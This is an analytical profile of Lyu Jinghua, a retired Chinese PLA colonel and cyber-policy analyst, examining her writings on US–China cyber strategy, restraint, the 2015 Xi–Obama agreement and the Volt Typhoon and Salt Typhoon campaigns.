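# Lyu Jinghua on cyber strategy, military AI and US–China dialogue

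## Who Lyu Jinghua is and what she has published

Lyu Jinghua (吕晶华, sometimes spelled Lü Jinghua) is a Chinese analyst of cyber conflict and US–China military relations. She served in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, for more than twenty years and retired as a colonel in 2016. In 2018 she became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and most of her known work in English dates from her time there. In 2021 she joined the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a Geneva organisation that mediates in conflicts. Her English publications are few and mostly short, but they are worth reading closely because she spent a decade in the PLA studying the United States before writing for American readers.

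### A student of America inside the PLA

The PLA is the army of the Chinese Communist Party. Xi Jinping, China's leader, chairs its highest command, the Central Military Commission. As chairman, he presented two officers with their promotions to general in July 2026, according to China Daily's *Two senior PLA officers promoted to rank of general* (2026).

The PLA has little recent experience of war, so it learns from other countries' wars and needs people whose job is to study the United States. Dean Cheng, in *PLA Perspectives on Network Warfare in “Informationized Local Wars”* (2022), told a commission that advises the US Congress that the PLA had not fought a war since 1979 but had watched others' wars carefully since at least the 1990s. Lyu gives a similar account from the Chinese side in *What Are China’s Cyber Capabilities and Intentions?* (2019). The 1991 Gulf War impressed Chinese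 strategists so much, Lyu wrote, that the PLA revised its basic strategic guideline two years later to prepare for high-technology war, and it revised its aims again in 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq.

Lyu did that job for the last ten years of her service, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, the PLA's main institute for military theory and strategy. The Academy publishes an edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a book that the PLA uses to teach its senior officers. Kania, in *The Latest Indication of the PLA’s Network Warfare Strategy* (2015), treats the book as authoritative and compares the Academy's 2013 edition with the one that the PLA's National Defense University published in 2015. The Academy's work is therefore closer to doctrine than a university department's would be, although the two competing editions suggest that the PLA allows more than one view.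 Lyu was on the Academy's staff when the 2013 edition came out, but that doesn't show that she contributed to it.

Her last post before she retired was research fellow at the Academy's Center on China-America Defense Relations. While serving, she also represented the PLA at the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing, the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore and the Seoul Defense Dialogue, conferences where military officers and officials meet foreign counterparts and scholars.

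### After the army

Lyu described the next step in an interview with The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy and politics, in November 2020. She had started thinking about "a very different type of career", and spent more than a year at the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, before Carnegie. (HD's biography of her can be read as placing Pangoal before her retirement. Her own account puts it afterwards, and so does Lawfare's *Lyu Jinghua*, an author biography on the American national security website.)

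At Carnegie, she worked in the Cyber Policy Initiative on what she called China–US cyber stability, which means keeping hacking and counter-hacking between the two countries from setting off a conflict neither wants. By the time of the interview, she was back in Beijing but still a Carnegie scholar. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace now lists her as a former scholar in its biography, *Lyu Jinghua*.

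According to HD's staff page, Lyu joined the organization in 2021 and is also a guest researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. The page is undated, so it is unclear whether she still holds either post in late 2026.

When she moved to HD, she went from writing about dialogue to working for an organisation that arranges it. Track I refers to official negotiations between governments. In Track II, scholars, retired officers and former officials meet unofficially, usually off the record, to try out ideas without committing anyone to them. Track 1.5 meetings also include serving officials acting in a private capacity. A typical example is the meeting that produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), the eighth in its series. Over four days in Beijing in October 2025, former officials and experts from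 both countries discussed semiconductors, artificial intelligence and mobile networks, then drew up recommendations. Another series, on AI and national security, met eleven times in five years. Its American head, Colin Kahl, counted a shared glossary of AI terms among its key outcomes, China Daily reported.

Participants in such meetings cannot bind a government, but they can discuss things that officials on duty find awkward, such as how a crisis would unfold. That makes the meetings useful, even if a glossary may look like a small result after five years. Lyu made roughly this argument in 2020, when she said that the two militaries had let many of their regular dialogues lapse and that think tanks needed room to work out crisis scenarios, find the riskiest points and suggest ways to stop escalation.

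### An interpreter in both directions

In The Wire China, Lyu describes her work at the Academy as trying to make people in China, especially in the military, understand what the United States was doing and why. She had to describe American policies and explain what had driven Washington to adopt them and what they meant for China. She saw this as offering a view of the United States that Chinese people did not often hear. In Washington, she set about doing the reverse, "giving the Western audience a voice from China".

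Lyu advises Chinese colleagues to drop the habit of using the word "American" when they try to understand US policy, because the interest groups behind it disagree about how to deal with China. She also said that elites in both countries had accepted a wrong conclusion, at least in part. American elites had concluded that engagement with China had failed, and Chinese elites that the international system would never welcome China as long as it kept its political system.

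Lyu arrived in Washington during a trade war. She recalled that some people there saw her only as a retired military officer and treated her with suspicion. Their impression changed when they got to know her, and she took this as a reason for more contact between ordinary Chinese and Americans. This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't account for people who continued to keep their distance.

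Lyu thought disagreements caused by misunderstanding made the exchange more worthwhile, and she found those caused by different national interests reasonable. She worried about people who argued from ideology alone and held that China could never be a peaceful or friendly counterpart under Communist Party rule. She called this very dangerous because the political regime is the only thing not open to negotiation.

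This is hard to dispute as a point about diplomacy, because a government will not bargain over its own existence. But it is an incomplete answer to the people she had in mind. Many of them would say that one-party rule matters because it affects how a state behaves, including how much it conceals and whether anyone inside it can hold leaders to a promise, and one can test that claim. Lyu also acknowledged in the same interview that Americans are not alone in their preoccupation with ideology. Asked why technology had become such a focus of the relationship, she said that Americans care most about the safety of personal data, while for China the most important thing about information is ideology, and keeping the flow of information from endangering social stability. If so, each side has put something close to its political system on the agenda, and the subject will be harder to keep out of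 the talks than she hoped.

### What she has published

Carnegie says Lyu has written extensively in Chinese on cybersecurity and cyber conflict, including in *China Military Science*, *International Review*, *Military Art Journal* and *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper. Her known English articles begin in October 2018, two years after she retired, so they show only the half of her work as an interpreter that was meant for foreigners.

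Lyu published one article in both Chinese and English. She wrote it with Ariel Levite, a Carnegie colleague and former senior official at the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission, and it appeared in *China Military Science* in October 2018. The Academy of Military Science, her former employer, is one of the journal's two sponsors, so it gave space to a retired officer and her foreign co-author, writing from an American think tank. The English version, Levite and Lyu's *Chinese-American Relations in Cyberspace* (2019), followed in January and argues for mutual restraint in cyberspace. It is not an exact translation, and the two authors mention updates and small changes. One addition is a discussion of the detention of Huawei's chief financial officer in Canada in December 2018, after the Chinese version was published.

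That article was one of five pieces on US–China cyber relations that Lyu published between October 2018 and the start of April 2019. For Lawfare she wrote a critique of the Pentagon's new strategy, *A Chinese Perspective on the Pentagon’s Cyber Strategy* (Lyu, 2018). In *Keeping China–U.S. Cyber Conflict Off the Cards* (Lyu, 2019), for East Asia Forum, she pointed out that the existing channels for talks on cybercrime and network emergencies all left out the militaries, and she suggested that think tanks begin with tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined crisis. She and Levite then compared the two countries' complaints in *Is There Common Ground in U.S.-China Cyber Rivalry?* (Lyu and Levite, 2019), for the Cipher Brief. In April 2019 she wrote about Chinese cyber capabilities for the International Peace Institute's Global Observatory.

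By 2020 Lyu's subject had widened, along with the US–China dispute, from military cyber operations to technology and trade. In August she and Jon Bateman, who had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, answered questions about the Trump administration's moves against two Chinese apps in *What Is the U.S. Ban on TikTok and WeChat All About?* (Bateman and Lyu, 2020). In September Lyu and Kalwani's *Navigating the U.S.-China Competition in Cyberspace* (2020), published in *Turkish Policy Quarterly*, described how the tensions had grown and how they converged in the competition over 5G networks. One article from her Carnegie years is not about cyberspace. Defense One's author page, *Lyu Jinghua*, summarises it as an undated opinion piece in which she warned that both sides, each afraid of looking weak, were raising the danger of armed conflict.

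The last and most ambitious item is a study of how cyber operations affect the systems leaders use to control nuclear weapons. It came out in April 2021 in English, as *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), and in Chinese, as *关于中美建立网络-核指挥、控制与通信系统稳定性的报告* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021). The Chinese edition opens with a list of participants, which puts Lyu, a retired PLA colonel, on Carnegie's team with Levite, George Perkovich and three others. It lists Lu Chuanying, Xu Manshu, Li Bin and Yang Fan as the Chinese side's team. The Chinese partner was a research centre at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, which counts the PLA's National Defense University among its founders and says its work serves China's top decision-makers on internet and foreign affairs.

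Carnegie lists that study first among her recent work. She has published less since then, which fits her move to HD, because people who arrange confidential talks tend to write less about them. None of these texts is mainly about military AI. In the 2020 interview, she mentioned artificial intelligence in passing, as a field where China was doing very well.

### How independent is her voice?

Lyu's articles express her own views, not PLA policy. *China’s Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare*, an article in the Jamestown Foundation's newsletter China Brief, warns that the writings of any one PLA author may not reflect the institution's broader stance. That caution applies even more to Lyu, who has left the PLA. In Lawfare, she introduced herself as "a Chinese cybersecurity analyst" and marked opinions as her own. Carnegie includes a notice in its publications that the views are the author's.

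Lyu's military service still shows in how she discusses Chinese policy. Her Global Observatory article explains that policy largely through official documents, especially the 2015 defence white paper, and she accepts their conclusion that China's posture is defensive. She described the theft of trade secrets, the sorest point for Americans, as an accusation that people keep making against the Chinese government and military. She then cited reports that such spying fell for some months after Xi and Barack Obama reached an agreement in 2015. If Xi's promise reduced the spying, Beijing presumably had some control over it, but she did not draw that inference. In the 2020 interview, four years after retiring, she still slipped into "we" when explaining why the PLA thinks defensively.

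Some of Lyu's statements suggest independence from Beijing, though some are stronger evidence than others. She said openly that China lagged in basic research and that the best Chinese students went to the United States because education there was much better. This was candid, but it cannot show much about her independence, because Beijing has reasons to persuade foreigners that China is weaker than they fear. Her remark that China's elite had drawn a wrong conclusion about the international system is stronger evidence. The strongest may be her article with Levite, which calls China's monitoring of its own internet "rather intrusive". But she shared the byline, and the English text differs in places from the Chinese one, so readers of *China Military Science* may not have seen the same words.

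Other officers have followed a similar path. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general, is director emeritus of the Academy centre where Lyu worked, and according to Peking University's *YAO Yunzhu* (2025) she now advises the secretariat of the Xiangshan Forum. *Yunzhu YAO*, a biography published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, places her on the academic committee of the Tsinghua centre that hosted Lyu. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, is a senior fellow at that centre. Minnie Chan of the *South China Morning Post* reported on a London workshop at which he assured Europeans that Beijing had no interest in being the world's policeman. Retired officers who can talk to foreigners evidently have a recognised place in Beijing. They therefore probably know the limits on what they can say, although this does not mean that anyone tells them what to say.

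That may be an advantage for Track II work. A former officer who had broken with the PLA could speak more freely, but would have trouble getting people at home to listen to what the Americans said. Lyu is useful to both sides as long as each believes that she understands the other and can still get a hearing in China. The disadvantage is to her readers. She is most informative on how American documents look from Beijing, because she spent ten years reading them professionally. Her summaries of Chinese policy are worth checking against the white papers she cites. When she declines to criticise Beijing, that is weak evidence of her private views.

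## Her reading of American and Chinese cyber strategy

Kania (2016), in *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order?*, described Lyu as a PLA lieutenant colonel who had written her dissertation on American thinking about cyber warfare and was becoming one of the army's experts on cyber conflict. So when the Pentagon released a summary of its new cyber strategy in September 2018, she was well placed to compare it with the two before it. Lawfare published her comparison a month later.

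### From active cyber defense to defend forward

Lyu thought the most important change was in the operating concept, the Pentagon's idea of how its cyber forces should work. In its first strategy, the Department of Defense (2011) introduced "active cyber defense", which meant using sensors, software and intelligence to find malicious activity in real time and stop it before it affected the Pentagon's own networks. The 2015 strategy dropped the term, although Lyu noted that the Pentagon kept using it. The Department of Defense (2018) then promised to "defend forward", which meant disrupting or halting malicious activity at its source, "including activity that falls below the level of armed conflict".

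The newer concept expands soldiers' work from guarding their own networks, as under the older one, to also operating in other people's. Lyu quoted General Paul Nakasone, who then led both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), as saying that the United States had to "act forward outside of our boundaries". She also expected the command's work to extend to civilian networks, because protecting military advantage includes protecting the commercial transport and ports that American forces depend on. Operators also act earlier, rather than waiting for an intruder to reach them.

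Lyu also compared how the Pentagon described its adversaries in 2011, 2015 and 2018. In 2011 it worried about insiders, small groups and tampered supplies as well as foreign governments. In 2015 it named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, along with Islamic State and criminals. In 2018 it concentrated on states and put China first. Lyu did not think the new order was accidental. She traced China's rise through other defence documents, from fourth place in June 2015 to second in February 2016 and first in 2018. She wrote that even this small change, coming months after Trump's tariffs, would signal to Beijing that America saw China as a potential adversary. America's cyber forces had also grown, and all 133 teams of its Cyber Mission Force were fully operational by May 2018, four months early.

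Lyu concluded that the new posture would produce a security dilemma. When other countries saw the strongest cyber power building more forces and turning to offence, they would feel less safe and respond in kind, even if Americans sincerely regarded their own moves as a response. She thought this especially dangerous in cyberspace, where operations are more likely to start an unintended crisis. As further evidence, she pointed out that the phrases "mitigate risks" and "control conflict escalation" from the earlier strategies had disappeared. She proposed self-restraint as an alternative to the new posture.

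### Checking her quotations

Her broad reading is right, because the 2018 summary does call for American operations to reach further out and start earlier. But several of her details are less well supported than they appear, and most of these exaggerate the change.

She treats the Department of Defense's 2015 strategy as if it were still about the Pentagon's own networks, but the line she quotes from it, on blunting an attack to prevent the loss of life or property, concerns attacks on the American homeland and American interests. The president or the defence secretary could already order the military to counter an "imminent" attack, although the Pentagon said it would first try to exhaust network defence and law enforcement. The Pentagon had therefore accepted a form of striking first in 2015, three years before it adopted "defend forward".

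Lyu also quoted the Pentagon's 2018 aim to "preempt, defeat, or deter malicious cyber activity", but left out the rest of the sentence, which limits the aim to activity against US critical infrastructure that could cause a significant incident. This limit weakens her contrast between the two countries, which relies on the quoted sentence. It doesn't fully refute the contrast, because the Pentagon's promise to disrupt malicious activity at its source has no such limit.

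The missing phrases only partly support Lyu's reading. "Mitigate risks" referred in 2011 to risks to American and allied capabilities, and in 2015 to risks to the Pentagon's own missions, so its loss has little to do with escalation. But controlling escalation was part of one of the Pentagon's five strategic goals in 2015, and its absence from the 2018 summary is evidence for her view. The summary also omits the Pentagon's 2015 promise that the United States would "always conduct cyber operations under a doctrine of restraint", which is stronger evidence that she overlooked. However, the summary still endorses UN norms, and because it is only seven pages long, it does not show whether the full strategy dealt with escalation.

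### Retaliation and preemption

Lyu contrasted the American concept of "defend forward" with China's principle of active defence. According to China's 2015 defence white paper, the country will not attack unless it is attacked, but will then "surely counterattack". Active defence also combines strategic defence with offence in operations and tactics. Lyu summarized the difference by saying that China prefers retaliation, while the United States prefers preemption.

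Lyu's contrast between active defense and defend forward compares two different kinds of thing, as she partly acknowledged. She explained that active defense guides all of China's military strategy, whereas an operational concept covers what a commander intends to do and with what resources. She also conceded that China had published no detailed official account of how active defense would work in cyberspace. These concessions greatly weaken the contrast. The United States also calls its overall purpose defensive, and it would be fairer to compare defend forward with the orders that Chinese commanders give their cyber forces. Those orders are secret, so outsiders rely on textbooks and journals.

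Most PLA writers are less defensive than Lyu. Kania found that their writing on information warfare consistently favoured a "first strike" and anticipated attacks on civilian infrastructure. She placed Lyu in an "institutionalist" school that saw a use for rules in cyberspace, but doubted that this was the mainstream view. The more hardline "realists" included Major General Ye Zheng of Lyu's own Academy, who wrote that the contest in cyberspace "does not differentiate between peacetime and wartime".

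Lyu and the textbooks may both be right. A government can resolve never to start a war and still plan to strike first in cyberspace once it decides that the other side has given it cause. A guideline that combines strategic defence with tactical offence allows for this. If this is China's position, Lyu described its policy accurately, but the policy offers American network operators little reassurance.

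In 2020 Lyu made the broader claim that the PLA as a whole is a defensive force, and said that doubting this was the biggest American misperception of it. She told The Wire China that China has fourteen neighbours and that the PLA's mission is already enormous. She also said that the PLA had learned from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan that battlefield victories mean nothing without a clear national objective, and that war would destroy the peaceful conditions China's economy needs. These are good reasons for Beijing to avoid a war, but they don't show how the PLA would behave in one, or what counts as defence. In the same interview, Lyu said that China would have to react to any action that it felt endangered peaceful reunification with Taiwan. Beijing would regard such a reaction as defending its own territory, though people in Taipei would probably disagree.

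### How strong is China?

Lyu's April 2019 article turned to American fears about what China can do. She continued her history from the Gulf War through the Academy's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, which she called the Chinese military's first public treatment of cyber warfare as a whole, to the 2015 white paper. From this she concluded that China had developed its cyber forces in response to other countries, especially the United States and Russia. She described China's main aims as preserving social stability and protecting critical systems, many of which ran on American products. Chinese people call the largest American suppliers, including Apple and Qualcomm, the "eight King Kongs".

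The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gives the opposing account in *China's Cyber Capabilities*, a chapter of its 2022 report to Congress. The commission reads the same white paper as China's first acknowledgement that it was building a force capable of offensive cyber operations. It agrees with Lyu about the Gulf War and about Chinese fears. It thinks the discovery of the computer worm Stuxnet in 2010 and Edward Snowden's allegations about American surveillance in 2013 probably convinced Communist Party leaders that they were highly vulnerable.

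Lyu rejected the idea that the best defence in cyberspace is a good offence. Following Li Daguang, a PLA senior colonel, she argued that a country with strong defences can survive the first round and answer with a precise counter-attack, which would hurt an attacker whose own defences are weak. The war in Ukraine has since given her argument some support. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, credited better Ukrainian defences with blunting some of Russia's most destructive attacks on infrastructure (*Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*, 2026). But by Lyu's own account China's defences were not strong. A country in that position might stay out of a cyber war, as she hoped, or decide that it had to win the first round.

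She offered mainly civilian figures to show that China lagged. China ranked 80th of 176 countries in a 2017 index of information and communication technology. Only 1.7 percent of websites used Chinese, while 53.9 percent used English. A Beijing security company reported that in 2018 China suffered the world's highest rate of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it stops working. The company counted more than 800 million a day.

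That last number is less alarming than it sounds, because Lyu herself reported that most of these attacks were scans and backdoor intrusions, and that domestic hackers carried out about 97 percent of them. This leaves roughly 24 million a day from abroad, and scans only look for weaknesses rather than break in. The index and the share of websites are accurate, but they have little to do with military strength. A large population with patchy internet access can lower a country's ranking without making its best hackers any worse. North Korea, for example, has few internet users but formidable hackers, who stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to the Chainalysis estimate that Sutton cites.

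The commission's chapter contains measures that relate more closely to China's ability to attack. The PLA reportedly had as many as 60,000 cyber personnel, about ten times the size of the US Cyber Mission Force. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, classed 18.2 percent of the units in China's main cyber force as offensive, compared with 2.8 percent at US Cyber Command. Between 2012 and 2021, Chinese hackers also exploited more previously unknown software flaws than hackers from any other country. These measures are rough too, since headcounts don't measure skill and states hide their best tools. The IISS still ranked China second to the United States and expected it to stay behind for at least ten years. It also judged China's core defences relatively weak. Lyu was therefore right that China trailed the United States and had relatively weak defences,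 but her figures didn't address its ability to attack, which was what worried Americans.

### The case for defend forward

American defenders of the strategy start by claiming that China and others are already attacking, in steps too small to justify a war. In 2018 the Pentagon wrote that China was eroding America's military lead by persistently taking sensitive information from public and private institutions. Threats of retaliation had deterred open conflict but not this activity. Cyber Command's answer is "persistent engagement". Since networks keep rivals in constant contact, its forces should contest intrusions constantly instead of waiting for one big enough to punish. If they are right, restraint lets the other side keep what it takes. In January 2026, a witness before the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was still describing an environment of "continuous contact".

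The Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* says the United States had by then carried out a "significant number" of operations under defend forward. No open cyber conflict with China followed, which is weak evidence against Lyu's fear of unintended escalation. The operations are secret, so the public cannot tell how many of them involved China, and the spiral she described could take longer than five years to develop.

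The commission sees the greater danger of escalation on the Chinese side. It reports that Chinese strategists believe cyber operations can deter an enemy, and the analyst Dean Cheng told it that they may envisage a series of steps, from publicising experiments to attacking important networks. An attack meant as a warning could easily provoke the other country instead. The commission also cites research by Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, who found that Chinese strategic writings do not cover the escalation risks of breaking into networks to prepare for a conflict. Lyu criticised the Pentagon for dropping a phrase about controlling escalation, but her former colleagues had apparently written little about these risks.

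The disagreement is mainly about motives. In a security dilemma, countries that mainly want to be safe end up threatening each other. If China is instead building the means to keep America out of a war over Taiwan, American restraint makes that easier and gets nothing in return. The order of events doesn't settle which motive is at work. China created its Strategic Support Force, which combined cyber, space and electronic warfare, at the end of 2015, so America's later policy of "defend forward" cannot have caused that reorganisation. But Stuxnet and the Snowden disclosures came before the reorganisation, so something like the spiral Lyu warned about was probably under way well before the document she blamed for it.

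### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

In 2019 Lyu argued that destructive attacks should be distinguished from espionage, and espionage for national security, which most countries practise, from espionage for economic gain. She also distinguished operations for which a government is responsible from those attributed to it on unreliable evidence. She thought most accusations against China rested on such evidence. She added that there was "no irrefutable evidence" of Chinese involvement in cyberattacks that aimed to cause destruction or had caused it.

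American officials have since accused China of two large campaigns that test this statement. Salt Typhoon is best known for breaking into telephone companies and collecting communications data. This is espionage on a very large scale, which fits her first distinction well. Volt Typhoon is harder to classify. Montgomery (2026) told a House hearing that its hackers had infiltrated transport networks, energy grids and water utilities without intending to attack immediately. A water utility holds few secrets worth years of effort, so the hackers probably wanted to be able to disrupt it later. Sutton says such access would let China disrupt military logistics and delay deployments in a conflict. She puts Salt Typhoon in the same category, which blurs a distinction that Lyu was right to want.

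Lyu's article does not account for preparation for an attack, which falls between espionage and destruction. Nobody has shown that Volt Typhoon destroyed anything, so that part of her statement still holds. Outsiders cannot see the plans that would show whether the hackers aimed to destroy anything. But she had reason to know in 2019 that little separates espionage from attack, because the 2013 textbook from her own Academy, which she cites in the article, describes how network reconnaissance "very easily transforms into attack".

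Beijing denies running these campaigns. Chinese government reports in 2024 blamed Volt Typhoon on a ransomware gang, which is hard to reconcile with intruders who stayed hidden instead of demanding money. In April 2026, agencies from Britain, Germany and Japan joined an American warning that Volt Typhoon and similar Chinese state-sponsored groups were working through hijacked home and office devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). These governments share intelligence, so their agreement is not fully independent, but it is still good evidence, though not irrefutable. Almost no secret operation can be proved irrefutably, and requiring such proof would also clear the United States. Cheung (2026), in *Cyber Lessons From Russia’s War in Ukraine*, notes that China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA in 2025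 of spending years inside China's national time service.

Experts disagree about how much of Volt Typhoon is left. The security company Dragos found that the group kept attacking American utilities through 2025 and that some breaches may never be discovered, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Kristina Walter of the NSA told a conference that the group had been "not successful" at persisting in critical infrastructure, The Record reported. Both accounts could be right if the hackers lost their old footholds and looked for new ones. The NSA and Dragos also each have an interest in their answer, since the NSA wants credit for driving the hackers out and Dragos sells protection to utilities.

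The United States also makes preparations. In 2018 the Pentagon said publicly that it would ready cyber capabilities for use in a crisis or conflict. According to a study by Chinese defence engineers, which Cheung summarises, the Americans planted malicious software before their January 2026 operation in Venezuela to interfere with the power grid in Caracas. If the engineers are right, both countries do what Washington accuses China of doing. That supports Lyu's warning about a security dilemma, but not her description of China's primary mission in cyberspace as "inherently defensive and non-destructive".

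### The two policies in 2026

American policy has continued in the direction that Lyu disliked. In March 2026 the White House (2026) published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, promising to use the "full suite" of defensive and offensive operations. The strategy breaks less with the past than its tone suggests, since the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy. In *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats*, Ferren objects that the strategy favours offence over defence and never mentions China.

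Dropping China from the list was probably not a friendly signal, although it would count as one by the method Lyu used in 2018. Six weeks later, Sutton told Congress that China was the most significant cyber challenge to the United States and that "a purely defensive posture is no longer sufficient". Ferren points out that the administration had also paused sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect trade talks, so the omission may have had more to do with trade than with military plans. Sutton's office was then writing a separate strategy for the Pentagon, which had already approved an overhaul of how it recruits and trains its cyber forces. She also expects artificial intelligence to make cyber operations faster and larger, which would leave officials less time to work out an intrusion's purpose.

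China reorganised its forces again in April 2024 and gave cyber operations their own branch, the Cyberspace Force. In June 2026 the national legislature removed the force's commander, Zhang Minghua, as a delegate without explanation. Cheung's survey of Chinese writing on the war in Ukraine is the best recent check on Lyu's picture of a defensive PLA, and it gives that picture mixed support. A minority of authors doubt that cyber operations can decide a war. Many want better protection for infrastructure, as Lyu did, and researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology recommend drills and "active cyber defense", a phrase the Pentagon used in 2011. Others, at the PLA's Information Engineering University, also want China to "seize the initiative in cyber warfare".

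The researchers who recommend those drills also assume that "there is no clear boundary between peace and war", which is close to the American idea of continuous contact. If planners in both countries believe this, a promise to use force only in retaliation barely limits either side in cyberspace, because each can say the other has already attacked.

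## Her case for restraint and shared rules in cyberspace

As an alternative to defend forward, Lyu proposed that the United States restrain itself first. In her Lawfare article, she expected this to lead to mutual restraint, then to non-binding agreements and, "as time goes on, formal treaties". She addressed the argument to Washington, which she thought could keep leading the writing of international rules if it showed restraint.

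In their long study of January 2019, Levite and Lyu argued that starting with self-restraint was practical because a government can do it without negotiations, ratification or inspections, and can tell the other side quietly. They hoped the two countries could later turn such steps into explicit and binding commitments. But neither text really explains why a rival would reciprocate instead of taking advantage, and all the later steps depend on the rival reciprocating.

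### The UN norms

Lyu took her examples of restraint from the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a panel of national experts who discuss how states should behave in cyberspace. It produced consensus reports in 2013 and 2015. She relied on two of its recommendations, that states should not attack critical infrastructure and that they should not impair the work of computer emergency response teams (CERTs), the specialists who help victims of an attack. Levite and Lyu mention that the second norm also comes with a duty not to use these teams for offence, much as medics in war keep their protection only if they don't fight.

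Lyu argued that the Pentagon should take these principles into account because it had endorsed the GGE's work in its 2018 strategy. She acknowledged that they were mainly for peacetime, while the Pentagon was also planning for war. Levite and Lyu discussed the weaknesses more openly, noting that the recommendations do not bind governments or represent their official views, that states often disagree about what they mean, and that the next round of talks failed in 2017.

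China has since strained the infrastructure norm Lyu recommended. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, argues in *Typhoons in Cyberspace* that China has gone beyond spying and stealing and prepared "hugely disruptive" operations against Western infrastructure. Whether that breaks the norm depends on whether "attack" includes preparing for one. If it doesn't, the hacking group Volt Typhoon could remain in a water utility's network for years without violating the norm.

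### What the 2015 agreement achieved

Lyu's main evidence that restraint works was the understanding that Xi and Obama announced in September 2015. They promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give companies a competitive advantage. Burke (2021) writes in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* that no Chinese leader had previously recognised the American distinction between hacking for profit and hacking for national security. Both presidents tacitly exempted hacking for national security. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red CyberPhone*, they also agreed to hold a dialogue twice a year, with a hotline for disputes over requests for help. Two months later the G20 leaders adopted almost the same promise.

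Lyu claimed that the agreement made relations more stable and that commercial spying fell, "at least in the first few months". She was right about relations. A year later, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found that much of the tension over hacking had eased.

Spying fell too, but the agreement probably contributed less than the timing suggests. The best data come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), in which the American security company FireEye reviewed 262 break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The number of active break-ins had started falling in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. FireEye attributed this to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure. The 90 percent drop over two years reported in Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) therefore includes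 many months before the agreement. Thirteen groups were still breaking into American, European and Japanese companies after the agreement. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected, so it could have mistaken stealthier hacking for a decline.

The restraint lasted between two and three years. In April 2018 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still saw little evidence of blatant violations (CNAS (2018)). In July, James Lewis, an American expert whom Lyu cites, said "Most people think it's holding" but warned that the trade war could break it (Mitchell (2018), *CSIS' Lewis*). Three weeks after Lyu's article came out on 19 October, Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the past year, according to C4ISRNET (2018). Reuters reported that he also told the audience that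 attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. Lyu's cautious wording was still defensible after Joyce's remarks, but she didn't tell her readers that security companies had been reporting new intrusions for months. In January she and Levite did mention "creeping doubts" in the United States.

In *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the relapse. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have taken diplomatic credit for a shift it had already planned, from noisy army hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have kept its word until tariffs and investment bans left it with little to gain from doing so. They note that Chinese attacks rose in Southeast Asia while falling in America, which suggests that diplomacy contributed to the American decline. The second explanation supports Lyu's case much better, because it would mean that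 China holds back when it gets something in return.

Burke adds that the presidents never defined the line between the two kinds of spying. Plans for a technology with both civilian and military uses might fall on either side, and the Trump administration blurred the line further by treating economic security as national security.

A bigger problem with using 2015 as evidence is that events did not follow Lyu's sequence. The United States had already decided not to spy for commercial gain, at least as it defined the term, according to The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017). This had not persuaded China to do the same. Then the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers in May 2014, and in the summer of 2015 reports spread that Washington was preparing sanctions. Beijing sent a senior official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate before Xi's visit. So the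 agreement is decent evidence that the two countries can negotiate restraint, and that it can do some good while it lasts, but it does little to show that if one country restrains itself first, the other will follow.

### Two lists of complaints

In March 2019 Lyu and Levite set out what the United States and China held against each other. Americans accuse China of stealing intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They also complain that Chinese hackers spy on the government, defence contractors and critical infrastructure, and could use that access to do serious damage at will. They believe that in a conflict China would use cyber operations to obstruct American forces on their way to Asia. Americans also suspect China of putting back doors in exported equipment, and accuse it of forcing companies to hand over technology in return for market access, subsidising their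 Chinese competitors and censoring the internet. They object, too, to its work with Russia at the UN on rules that would constrain the United States.

The complaint about access to infrastructure fits Volt Typhoon well, though it came four years before anyone exposed that operation. Lyu therefore knew of this worry when she left preparation out of her categories, a month after the complaint was made.

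China's complaints start from its dependence on companies such as Cisco, IBM, Intel and Oracle. The Chinese fear that these suppliers could cut them off, by choice or under pressure from Washington. They cite Microsoft's decision in 2014 to stop supporting Windows XP, and the American ban, which Trump later reversed, on selling components to the phone maker ZTE. They worry that Western governments will use social media to stir up unrest, and that Western control of the internet's address system could let someone disconnect the whole country. They consider American warnings about Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, hypocritical because the Snowden documents led to reports that the NSA had broken into Huawei's own networks. They see the campaign against Huawei's 5G equipment as part of an effort to stop China's rise.

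Lyu and Levite said they had "no way of gauging" whether either side's fears were justified, but had no doubt that both sides' fears were genuine. That is a sensible starting point for dialogue, but it leaves open how much restraint could help, because many of these fears concern what the other side could do. A US promise not to cut off chip supplies, for example, would not persuade Beijing to keep depending on American chips.

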